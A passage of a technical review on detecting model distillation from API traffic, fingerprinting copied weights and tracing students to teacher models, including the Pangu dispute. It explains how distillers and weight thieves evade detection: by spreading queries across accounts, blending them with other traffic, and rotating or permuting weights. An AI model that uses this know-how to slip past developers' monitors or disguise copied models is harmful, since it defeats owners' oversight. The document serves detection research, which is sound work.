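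### Comparing traffic with ordinary use

Researchers have tried for years to detect model copying from queries alone. PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, was designed for image classifiers. For each new image from a user, it measures the distance to the most similar earlier image that got the same label. In ordinary use, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. An attacker who makes many images by slightly altering old ones produces a different pattern. The attacker's distances might be 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9, while an ordinary user's might be 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7. PRADA raises an alarm when the distances fail a statistical test for a bell curve.

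PRADA's original procedure doesn't carry over well to language. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested it on text in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, and it flagged 51.6 per cent of honest users and 49.0 per cent of attackers. A distiller's questions can be natural sentences from many sources, so the distances between them needn't look unusual.

Liu and colleagues' own detector compares a whole batch of queries with past traffic that the developer believes to be honest. It works as follows:

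1. Turn each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, using a small public language model.
2. Draw two random batches of honest queries and compute how different they are. Repeat this 1,000 times, and set the threshold so that 95 per cent of the scores fall below it.
3. Collect a window of 1,500 new queries, from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service.
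4. Compare the window with 20 batches of honest queries and average the scores.
5. Flag the window if the average exceeds the threshold.

The score is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Let $k$ be a measure of similarity between two embeddings, which is 1 for identical queries and close to 0 for very different ones. For an honest batch $X$ and a new batch $Y$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(X,Y) = \bar{k}(X,X) + \bar{k}(Y,Y) - 2\,\bar{k}(X,Y)$$

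where $\bar{k}(X,X)$ is the average similarity between two different queries in $X$, $\bar{k}(Y,Y)$ is the same for $Y$, and $\bar{k}(X,Y)$ is the average similarity between a query from $X$ and one from $Y$. Suppose honest queries have an average similarity of 0.2 to each other. If the new batch is also honest, the score is about 0.2 + 0.2 − 2 × 0.2, which is zero. If the new batch consists of variations on the data-analyst prompt, they might have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the honest queries. The score is then 0.2 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.1, or 0.9, although no single query in the batch looks suspicious.

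Liu and colleagues tested this on fourteen pairings of attack queries with ordinary ones. The attack queries included medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and Wikipedia-based text, while the ordinary ones came from sources such as film reviews, news articles and real chatbot conversations. They also adapted older detectors, including PRADA and Mahalanobis distance, to work on the same windows. The table gives the share of windows each method flagged at different proportions of attack queries.

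| Share of attack queries in the window | MMD | Mahalanobis distance | PRADA, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false positives) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

MMD's false-positive rate is well below the 5 per cent one might expect from the threshold, probably because step 4 averages 20 comparisons, while each score in step 2 comes from only one. Mahalanobis distance does better on the most diluted attacks but flags one in seven honest windows.

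These are very good results for a method that uses only prompts and was given no examples of attacks. But the test was easier than a developer's real problem in one respect, because each pairing had its own set of ordinary queries, often for a single task such as judging film reviews, whereas a commercial chatbot's customers ask about many subjects.

An attacker can also choose queries that look more ordinary. Liu and colleagues tried this on a film-review task where guessing gets about half the answers right. When attack queries made up 5 per cent of the window, detection fell from 84 to 70 per cent, but the student's accuracy also fell, from 76 to 67 per cent. At 10 per cent, using ordinary-looking queries didn't help the attacker at all. The researchers warn that a more determined attacker might do better.

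The detector is more vulnerable to attack queries in its baseline. When they made up 5 per cent of the baseline traffic, it flagged 62.7 per cent of honest windows, because these no longer matched the baseline. It also caught almost none of the windows with the same 5 per cent of attack queries, which now looked normal. If distillation campaigns have been running since 2024, as the US agencies say, a developer can't assume that its old traffic is free of attack queries.

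### Spreading the queries over accounts

The February campaigns against Claude averaged about 670 exchanges per account (16 million divided by 24,000), so a developer that tested each account separately would often have too few queries to fill a 1,500-query window. In a test on five of the fourteen pairings, where attack queries made up 5 per cent of the traffic, the detection rate fell from 74.4 per cent with 1,500-query windows to 1.2 per cent with 100-query windows.

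The developer could instead put all its customers' traffic into one window, but then the attack queries are a small minority. If they make up a share $\rho$ of the window and the rest is ordinary, the expected score is

$$\rho^2 \times D$$

where $D$ is the score for a window made up entirely of attack queries. At 5 per cent, the score is only a four-hundredth of $D$. At 1 per cent, it is a ten-thousandth. Random variation in the score shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of queries, so detecting half the share takes about four times as many. To detect a 1 per cent share as reliably as the 1,500-query window detects 5 per cent, a developer would need something like 37,500 queries. A large service receives that many quickly. But at that sensitivity, a school holiday or a popular new app could also change the traffic enough to raise an alarm.

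Linking the accounts is far more effective. A hundred accounts with 670 exchanges each make a window of 67,000 queries, and if they all belong to one distiller, nearly every query in it is part of the attack. The developer can identify which accounts to group by looking for shared payment methods and synchronised timing, both of which Anthropic found in DeepSeek's traffic. The distiller can best respond by mixing in other people's requests, as Anthropic says one network of more than 20,000 accounts did. That only helps if attack queries are a very small share of the mixture, since MMD caught every window in which they made up a quarter.

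Liu and colleagues' detector does not use account records. They suggest adding these records, along with timestamps and usage limits, all of which a developer already has.

### What activations could add

A model that is being distilled has nothing hidden in it, unlike a backdoored model. Its activations depend only on its weights and the text it processes. If a consultancy and a distiller send the same prompt, the activations are the same apart from rounding, so no probe can distinguish the two senders.

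Activations can still make the text easier to classify, or let a developer classify it with less compute. A developer could use the teacher's own activations as the embeddings in a test like MMD. Liu and colleagues didn't try that, but they compared five public embedding models. The average of the detection rate and the share of honest windows passed ranged only from 94.8 to 96.7 per cent across the models. In windows where 5 per cent of queries were attacks, the detection rate varied more, from 52.0 to 72.1 per cent. Better embeddings might therefore help mainly against campaigns that spread their queries thinly through the traffic.

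The case for using activations is stronger for requests that are suspicious on their own, such as attempts to make a model reveal its protected reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* treats protecting individual requests separately from investigating coordinated campaigns. For individual requests, a developer needs a classifier that uses little enough compute to run on every request. A probe adds about as little compute as a classifier can, because it uses activations the model has already computed.

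Anthropic described a system of this kind in *Constitutional Classifiers++* in January 2026. It is designed to stop people from getting dangerous help with subjects such as biological weapons, not to stop distillation. A probe on Claude's activations screens every exchange, and a larger classifier reviews only the ones the probe flags. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because each one triggers a second check, not a refusal.

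Suppose the larger classifier uses 100 units of compute per exchange and the probe uses 1. If the probe sends 5 per cent of exchanges to the larger classifier, the average is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units per exchange. If the larger classifier wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the honest exchanges it reviews, the system refuses 0.05 per cent of honest traffic. The weakness is that anything the probe misses never reaches the larger classifier. Anthropic reported that the complete system used 40 times less compute than a baseline in which a large classifier reads every exchange, and that it refused 0.05 per cent of production traffic.

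Anthropic's defence against reasoning extraction also has two stages. 许 reports that it runs on models including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and that its false-positive rate is below 0.1 per cent, close to that of the safeguards against biological weapons. The first stage could be a probe, but both stages could just as well read text. Neither 许 nor Anthropic's February description of its classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" tools mentions activations, so it isn't established that any laboratory's distillation classifier reads them.

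*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can also judge a conversation itself. After Claude has replied to a user, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. This takes little extra compute because Claude's stored computations from the conversation are still available, so it has to process only the instruction and write a few tokens. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The method reuses internal computations, but nobody has to interpret them because the assessment is text.

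Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. However, they designed it to detect misuse in general, and it assesses one conversation at a time. The data-analyst prompt, read alone, would give a model no more evidence of misuse than it would give a person.

### Ten million requests

Suppose a service handles ten million requests, of which 10,000 come from distillers. A classifier catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It raises 9,000 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so slightly more than half of the flagged requests are legitimate. If only 1,000 requests come from distillers, it raises 900 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 8 per cent of the alarms are correct. The developer might accept that if an alarm merely blocks one answer, but it could hardly close an account on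 that evidence.

Counting alarms by account makes detection much more accurate. Suppose every account sends 100 requests, so the 10,000 distillation requests come from 100 accounts and the honest ones from 99,900. The developer investigates any account with at least three alarms. If false alarms occur independently, an honest account has a 1.5 in 10,000 chance of reaching three, so about 15 honest accounts are investigated. All 100 distilling accounts also reach three, so 87 per cent of the accounts investigated are distilling.

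Even a classifier that caught only one distillation request in ten would have a 99.8 per cent chance of flagging at least three requests from a distiller's account. But if the distiller spread the same requests over 2,000 accounts, with five requests each, the chance for each account would fall below 1 per cent, and the developer would again have to work out which accounts belonged together.

The assumption that false alarms are independent fails for some honest customers. Among other things, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and a company that marks school essays does much the same. If one of the essay company's requests resembles distillation, thousands probably do, and the company will exceed any threshold based on the number of alarms. Counting more alarms or probing the activations would not show that it is honest, so the developer has to find out who the customer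 is and what it does with the answers.

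## How can copied weights be recognised in a suspect model?

Someone who copies a model's weights, by theft or in breach of a licence, usually changes them before releasing the model. They may fine-tune the model, prune it (delete parts to make it smaller) or merge it with others. An investigator who has both sets of weights can still recognise most of these copies, though this is harder if the copier has disguised the weights. A test must also avoid misidentifying similar models that were trained from scratch as copies.

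### Why copies stay close to their source

Training starts from random numbers, and two developers who start from different ones end up with unrelated weights, even if they use the same data. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's finished weights only a little. In *HuRef*, Zeng and colleagues (2023) treated the weights as one long vector and observed that its direction hardly changes once the original training has converged, even through continued training and fine-tuning.

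The obvious test is therefore the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) compared Mistral-7B with a copy quantised to about four bits and got a similarity of 0.998. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

A copier can easily defeat this test. Take a network with two inputs and two neurons:

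$$f(x_1,x_2) = 3\max(0,\ x_1+2x_2) - \max(0,\ 2x_1-x_2)$$

Its weights, listed as two incoming weights for each neuron and then the two outgoing weights, are (1, 2, 2, −1, 3, −1). A fine-tuned copy might have (1.1, 2, 2, −0.9, 3, −1.1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.999 to the original. If the copier instead swaps the two neurons in the original, the list becomes (2, −1, 1, 2, −1, 3), and the cosine similarity falls to −0.3. The network still gives the same answer to every input, because it adds the same two terms in reverse order.

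Where a model doesn't cut off negative values, the copier can also rotate its vectors. Without the two max functions, the network above computes $x_1 + 7x_2$. If the copier rotates its pair of hidden values by 90 degrees and adjusts the outgoing weights to match, the list of weights becomes (−2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 3). The new network still computes $x_1 + 7x_2$, but the cosine similarity between its weights and the original weights is 0.

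However, instead of comparing individual weights, an investigator can multiply each neuron's incoming weights by its outgoing weight, add the results, and compare the totals. Neither disguise changes the total, which is 3 × (1, 2) − 1 × (2, −1) = (1, 7) for the original, swapped and rotated versions. The fine-tuned copy's total is (1.1, 6.99).

### Fingerprints from weights

*HuRef* does this for transformers. One of its products is

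$$E\,W_Q^\top W_K\,E^\top$$

where $E$ contains the embeddings of chosen tokens, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that an attention block uses to decide which positions to read. If a copier rotates the outputs of both matrices by $R$, the product contains $R^\top R$, which cancels. Having $E$ at both ends cancels a reordering of the residual stream in the same way. HuRef forms similar products from the other attention matrices and the feed-forward block, and measures their cosine similarity between models. According to *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), it also turns the result into an image that people can compare by eye, with a cryptographic proof so that the owner doesn't have to publish the weights.

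Someone who copies a model can change its weights so that these products no longer match the original's. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) rotated the residual stream of Llama-2-7B in *Independence Tests for Language Models* and changed the scaling factors between its layers to compensate. The model's outputs stayed the same, but its HuRef scores against the original fell to between 0.08 and 0.10, no higher than those of some independently trained models.

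*SELF* (2025) describes the opposite problem, false accusation. The score depends on which tokens go into $E$, so the researchers could choose tokens that made the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B look very similar to Llama-2-7B. An accuser should therefore have to fix the tokens before seeing the suspect model.

Some later methods compare the singular values of weight matrices, which measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions and don't change when someone rotates or reorders its rows. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1 for one such method on 29 pairs of models, but an adapted version of HuRef also scored 1, so those pairs were too easy to show which method was better. Another later method, AWM, matches up the layers of two models and compares their attention matrices. In tests reported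 in *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026), AWM scored below 0.01 on all 27 pairs of unrelated models and above 0.99 on all 20 pairs that shared a base model.

Bin Adil and Aamir combined several such signals in a public tool that reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model. It identified the right parent for all 13 derived models in their main test and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. A sample of that size could still be consistent with a false-positive rate of nearly 3 per cent, and the rate could be higher because the same few models appear in many of the pairs. The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers.

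Merged models are easier to recognise than one might expect, because merging is mostly averaging. If two parents have weights of 0.2 and 0.6 at some position and the merged model has 0.3, the mixture at that position is 75 per cent the first parent and 25 per cent the second. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted such proportions over about half a million positions for each type of matrix. For Monarch-7B, they estimated proportions of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, close to the 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 its maker had published. The investigator has to supply a list of possible parents, and the proportions are misleading if a true parent is missing from it.

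### Fingerprints from activations

An investigator can also give both models the same prompts and compare their activations. They can't compare individual neurons directly, since the copier may have reordered them. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the pattern of similarities between the prompts' activations in one model matches the pattern in the other.

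Let $X$ be a table of the suspect's activations at one layer, with one row per prompt, after subtracting the average row. Let $Y$ be the same table for the original model. Then $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ contain the dot product of every pair of prompts, and

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

Suppose the original's centred activations on three prompts are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). A copy with its two neurons swapped has (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, −1). Both models give the same table of dot products:

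$$K = L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The CKA is therefore 1. An unrelated model with only one neuron might have activations of 1, −1 and 0. The products of matching entries sum to 2, the squares sum to 10 and 4, and the CKA is 2/√40, or 0.32. CKA can compare models of different widths, which helps when the suspect has been pruned.

Zhang and colleagues used 200 samples from a question-answering dataset. Models derived from Llama-2-7B had an average CKA of 0.96 with it, and unrelated models averaged 0.24. The table compares Zhang and colleagues' measurements for REEF, HuRef and plain cosine similarity. The merged model's scores compare it with its three parents, and the other scores compare each model with Llama-2-7B.

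| Suspect model | Plain cosine | HuRef | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, fine-tuned on 370 million tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Chinese-Llama-2, 13 billion tokens | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Llemma, 700 billion tokens | 0.01 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Sheared-Llama-2.7B, pruned and retrained | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| EvoLLM-JP, merged from three models | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Llama-2-7B with its dimensions reordered | 0.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

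REEF looks by far the most robust, but some of the figures need care. Plain cosine similarity fell to 0.03 on a model fine-tuned on 1.8 billion tokens, while HuRef still gave 0.999. Fine-tuning can hardly have changed the weights that much. The low score may come from a slightly larger vocabulary, which would shift every later number in the flattened list of weights out of alignment. HuRef's 0.23 for Llemma is a more serious failure, because an unrelated pair, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B, scored 0.38 in Chen, Shang and Liu's tests. REEF's three scores for FuseChat match, to four decimal places, its scores for three pruned Llama models in the same table, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

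REEF's false-positive rate depends on the prompts. With prompts from film reviews, *SELF* found a similarity of 0.68 between Llama-2-7B and an unrelated model, so an investigator can't reuse a threshold chosen for one set of prompts with another. REEF is also better at finding a suspect's model family than its exact parent. When *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) included close relatives of the true parent among the candidates, REEF ranked the right parent first for 15 of 22 suspects and in the top three for 21.

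*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the suspect with the original using only the activation direction associated with refusing harmful requests. The similarity stays above 0.9 after fine-tuning or quantisation and is near zero for models from unrelated families. It falls to about 0.5 if somebody has broken the model's safety training, so an intermediate score may be a sign of tampering.

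### A test with a p-value

None of these scores has a natural threshold. Zhu and colleagues obtained one from the fact that the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. The random starting weights favour no order, and standard training methods treat all neurons alike. If somebody trained the suspect separately, its fifth neuron has no reason to resemble the original's fifth neuron more than any other. In an undisguised copy, each neuron resembles the one in the same place. The test has five steps:

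1. Take one weight matrix from the same feed-forward block of each model, with one row per neuron.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every row in one matrix with every row in the other.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing of neurons with the highest total similarity.
4. Measure how well the pairing preserves the original order, and convert this to a p-value, the chance of a match at least this good if the models are independent.
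5. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

The chance that five neurons all line up in the same order by accident is 1 in 120. For ten neurons, it is 1 in 3.6 million. Real layers have thousands of neurons, so a copy can produce an extremely small p-value.

Zhu and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. For all 69 related pairs, the p-value was below about 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number their software could store normally. The related models included Llemma, on which HuRef had failed. For the 141 independent pairs, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected, so an investigator who sets the threshold at 0.001 wrongly flags about one independent pair in a thousand. This guarantee requires assumptions about the training of only one of the two models, so an owner doesn't have to trust the suspect's maker.

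The researchers also trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random starting weights, and the test correctly treated them as independent. It linked miqu-1-70b, the model leaked from Mistral in 2024, to Meta's Llama-2-70B, so the leaked model had itself reused Llama's weights.

Reordering the neurons breaks this version of the test, so Zhu and colleagues built another for disguised copies. In most current models, each neuron in a feed-forward block has two sets of incoming weights, called gate and up, and a copier who reorders one set has to reorder the other in the same way. The robust test pairs the neurons of the two models once by their gate activations and once by their up activations, then checks whether the two pairings match, as they do in a copy whatever the order of its neurons. This version has no proven p-value, but its results on the 141 independent model pairs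 were again spread almost evenly. It identified the rotated Llama-2-7B that had evaded HuRef, and it still worked after the researchers retrained any one feed-forward block from scratch.

The robust test also works on parts of models. Meta made Llama-3.2-3B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B, and the test identified which of the larger model's 32 layers became the smaller model's 28. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) describes another method that gives p-values and works on models with different tokenizers or numbers of layers.

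A very small p-value shows that two models share an origin, but not which came first. Two legitimate fine-tunes of Llama will test as related even though neither was copied from the other, so the investigator still needs release dates or training records to establish who copied whom. A student model trained only on another model's outputs normally tests as independent, because it has its own random initialisation.

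### The Pangu dispute

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later a little-known group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of copying. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argued that Huawei had taken Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, converted it into a mixture of experts and continued training it.

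For their fingerprint, they computed the standard deviation of the numbers in each of four attention matrices in every layer, which gave four curves across the depth of the model. The correlations between Pangu's curves and Qwen's were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927, whereas most other pairs of models in their comparison had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. As a check, they showed that a Qwen mixture-of-experts model had kept curves similar to those of the ordinary model it was built from.

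Huawei denied the accusation the next day. Its laboratory said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The accusers had also found a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code (zhangxinyue, 2025). Huawei said it had referred to other open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice is evidence of copied code, but someone can reuse code without reusing weights. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy.

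The fingerprint is weaker evidence than a score of 0.927 implies, because the method reduces a matrix with millions of weights to one number. For example, if the spread of the weights is 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the four layers of one model and 10, 21, 29 and 40 in another, the correlation is 0.998, even if no individual weights match. Any two models will score highly if the spread of their weights changes in a similar way from layer to layer.

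Chen, Shang and Liu later applied the same method to their 27 unrelated pairs, and five scored above 0.927, including the pair of Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B at 0.956. If an investigator initially saw a 10 per cent chance that Huawei had copied Qwen, then with a false-positive rate of 5 in 27, a score of at least 0.927 would raise that chance only to about 38 per cent, even if every real copy scored that high. The rate is a rough estimate, because the 27 pairs come from just eight models, all smaller than Pangu, but it is far too high to support an accusation of plagiarism.

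The correlation was a reasonable ground for suspicion, and it doesn't clear Huawei either. Comparing the matrices themselves would be much more informative. In the same tests by Chen, Shang and Liu, AWM scored Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model from the same company, at 0.67, and every unrelated pair at less than 0.01. Because Huawei and Alibaba had both published their weights, outsiders could run such a test without either company's help.

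### When only the answers are available

Someone who steals a closed model can sell access to it without publishing any weights. The owner then has to rely on the suspect model's answers, and simply comparing them with the original's doesn't work well. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama, a fine-tune of Llama-2, had next-token probabilities further from Llama-2's than those of two independently trained models were.

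The owner can plant a fingerprint in the model before it leaves the owner's control. The usual method is to train in a harmless backdoor, so that a secret prompt produces a secret answer. If the answer is ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, an unrelated model has about a 1 in 10⁴⁵ chance of producing it by chance, so one successful query is nearly conclusive. The owner must be able to prove that it chose the answer in advance, because otherwise it could search the suspect model for an odd response and claim to have planted it. According to *ImF* (2025), a method called Chain & Hash uses cryptography to select the answers, but such prompts and answers have no natural connection. This makes them easier for a thief to notice and remove.

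*KinGuard* (2026) avoids a fixed answer. The owner trains the model on a special set of texts (for 300 passes in the experiments) and later tests whether the suspect model continues those texts better than comparable texts. Either way, the owner has to do extra training before release, so they can't protect a model that has already leaked.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a fingerprint that the owner doesn't have to plant. Models memorise recent training examples slightly better than early ones. If the owner shuffled the training data and recorded the order, it can measure the probability the suspect model assigns to each example and check whether later examples tend to get higher probabilities. Any correlation between an independent model's probabilities and that order is due to chance, because the order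 was random and the model's maker never used it, so this test also gives exact p-values.

The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the owner needs many examples. With $n$ examples, a correlation of $\rho$ is about $\rho\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations from zero. Five million tokens make about 78,000 examples of 64 tokens each. A correlation of 0.02 would then be 5.6 standard deviations from zero, a p-value of about 1 in 100 million.

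Kuditipudi and colleagues used 5 million tokens for each of 12 models fine-tuned from OLMo, and 100,000 tokens for each of 29 fine-tuned from Pythia. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six of these models. Fine-tuning had badly damaged the three Pythia models with the highest p-values, so a thief would have gained little from them. The test needs more tokens when the copied model has been trained for longer. After OLMo-1.7 had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, the test needed 256 million tokens to get a p-value below 10⁻⁴. If the interface doesn't provide the probabilities, the owner can estimate them from text alone.

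Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested cases where the owner can't query the suspect model and has only text it may have written, such as social media posts. One method counts phrases in the text that match different parts of the training data. It needed a lot of text. With 640,000 tokens from an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.30, and with 1.28 million it was 0.025. Another method repeats the end of the training run on reshuffled data, then checks whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than the new versions do. It needed only a few hundred tokens, but in small-scale tests it stopped working once the thief had fine-tuned the model on 1 per cent as much data as it was originally trained on.

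| Black-box test | What the owner must have prepared or kept | What the owner needs from the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Planted secret answer | Extra training before release, and proof of the secret's date | As little as one answer |
| Training order, with queries | The order of its shuffled training data | 100,000 to 5 million tokens, or far more after long retraining |
| Training order, matching phrases | The same, plus a searchable index of the data | Over a million tokens of text |
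| Training order, with reshuffled retraining | The same, plus a late checkpoint and the compute to retrain | A few hundred tokens of text |

All the training-order tests are easier for the owner to run than for a court to check, because the evidence depends on data that developers often want to keep secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of the record, such as the order in which Wikipedia articles appeared in training.

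## Can it be shown that a model was trained on another model's outputs?

Fingerprints that detect copied weights usually can't link a distilled model to its teacher, because the student has its own weights. Many different sets of weights can produce the same text, so training the student to write like the teacher doesn't have to make their weights similar. DeepSeek, for example, made some of its smaller models by training Qwen models on answers from its large model, R1. A weight test would link one of these models to Qwen but not to R1.

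Similar behaviour is weak evidence of distillation, even though a student model does inherit behaviour from its teacher. In *Leave It to the Experts*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that models trained on similar data behave alike even without distillation, which leads to false alarms. The web also contains a lot of chatbot text, so a developer who has never queried Claude will probably still train on some of its answers. Prompting a suspected student to reveal its teacher is no more reliable. Li and colleagues tried a method that does this with manipulative prompts, and it didn't pick out the distilled model in any of nine tests.

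An investigator therefore has to show that the suspect model is closer to a particular teacher than a model not trained on that teacher's outputs would be. Researchers have tried several baselines for this comparison, such as an earlier version of the suspect model, and some require much more access than others.

### With the student's weights

Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, assumed that the investigator has the student's weights and can query several candidate teachers, but has no training data. They worked with image models. For classifiers, the method has three steps:

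1. Train a small network to generate images that the student classifies confidently. The images must also produce activations with roughly the average and spread that the student recorded during its own training.
2. Show the images to the student and to each candidate teacher, and compare the probabilities they give to each class.
3. Name the teacher whose probabilities are closest to the student's.

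If the student gives class $i$ the probability $p_i$ and a teacher gives it $q_i$, the score for one image is

$$s = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the student gives an image an 80 per cent chance of being a cat and 20 per cent of being a dog. A teacher that says 70 and 30 scores about 39, and one that says 50 and 50 scores about 5.

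The table gives the average accuracy over different numbers of test inputs.

| Student models | Candidate teachers | Guessing | Best baseline | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifiers | 4 | 25% | 52% | 83% |
| ImageNet classifiers | 3 | 33% | 39% | 67% |
| Text-to-image models | 3 | 33% | 80% | 96% |

The paper's headline gains of 59.6, 71.2 and 20.0 per cent are relative improvements over the best baseline, so the first is a rise from 52 to 83 per cent. The method uses the student's weights only to create the test images, and calculates the score by comparing outputs. For text-to-image models, the researchers gave every model an empty prompt and the same starting noise, so they didn't need to create inputs.

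These tests always included the true teacher among the candidates, which makes them easier than a real investigation. Shi and colleagues also tried a yes-or-no version on 30 pairs of a possible teacher and a text-to-image student. The student had learned from that teacher in ten of the pairs. With 50 inputs, the test was right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for always answering "no". The method becomes unreliable when matching the teacher counts for less than half of the training objective, because the student's outputs can then be as far from its teacher's as from an independent model's. The researchers leave language models to future work.

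### Proxies built from text

Li and colleagues tried to detect distillation from the way a language model routes tokens to particular sub-networks, or experts. They suspected that a student of a mixture-of-experts model picks up its teacher's routing pattern. Many models don't have experts, though, and an outsider can't see the routing in a closed model that does.

To solve this, they trained a proxy, the open mixture-of-experts model Moonlight-16B-A3B, to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers to 280 prompts. They then recorded how often the proxy used each expert on each subject, and which experts it used together. They could train a second proxy on a student's answers, record the same patterns, and compare the two. Experts are numbered arbitrarily, so the comparison matches them in the way that makes the two proxies' patterns most similar.

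To test the methods, researchers trained pairs of small models on nine datasets, using R1's answers for only one model in each pair. They then checked whether each method could identify the distilled model.

| Method | What it reads from the student | Correct pairs out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of hidden states | Activations | 4 |
| Similarity of text embeddings | Text | 6 |
| Classifier of writing style | Text | 7 |
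| Expert routing, student's own | Internal routing | 8 |
| Expert routing, student's proxy | Text | 9 |

The method using the student's own routing was right for eight of the nine pairs, which Li and colleagues report as 94 per cent accuracy because they average over four subjects of unequal size. The method using proxies scored 100 per cent, but the two methods differ by only one pair of coding models. Random guessing would get at least seven pairs right about 9 per cent of the time, so nine pairs are too few to rank the better methods. One model in every pair was distilled, so the experiment also gives no false-positive rate.

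The text-only version examines the internals of the proxies, whose only information about the two suspects came from 280 answers from each. The result is evidence that those answers carry a trace of the teacher that can be detected through a proxy. It is much weaker evidence that R1's routing patterns passed to its students, since nobody compared the students with R1's actual routing.

### With an earlier version of the student

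If the suspect's maker has published an earlier version, the investigator can use it as the innocent model. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, measured how well the suspect and the earlier version each predict a candidate teacher's answers. If $\ell_R$ is the earlier version's average loss per token on those answers and $\ell_S$ is the suspect's, the teacher's score is

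$$s = \ell_R - \ell_S$$

Suppose teacher A writes simple prose, and the loss on its text falls from 0.55 for the earlier version to 0.50 for the suspect. Teacher B's writing is more unusual, and the loss on its text falls from 1.40 to 0.90. The suspect predicts A's text better, but later training reduced its loss on B's text by ten times as much, so B is more likely to be the teacher.

The researchers distilled small students from three teachers and kept the 19 that had improved. With four candidate teachers, the student's loss alone identified the right teacher for only 2 of the 19. Subtracting the student's loss from its earlier version's loss identified the right teacher for all 19. In one experiment, the method ranked the true teacher first after the student had trained on only 32 of that teacher's answers. The method also picked R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of all seven public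 models known to have learned from it, although the researchers didn't know exactly how their makers had trained them.

It is harder to decide whether any of the candidates was the suspect's teacher. Rawat and colleagues accuse the best candidate only if its lead over the second best is significantly above a threshold on two sets of prompts. To count false accusations, they removed the true teacher from the list and checked whether they would accuse another candidate.

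| Suspects | How they set the threshold | True teacher detected | Wrong teacher accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 students made for the study | On other students, including some with the same teacher | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| The same 19 students | Only on students of other teachers | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| 7 public students of R1 | On the other six | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The second row best matches the situation of an owner who doesn't yet know whether anyone has distilled their model. In that row, the test wrongly identified a model as a suspect's teacher in about a quarter of cases. All the suspects had been distilled from some teacher, so the study doesn't give a false-positive rate for models that weren't distilled from any. The test also missed six of the seven students of Llama-3.3-70B, the only teacher that doesn't write out long reasoning.

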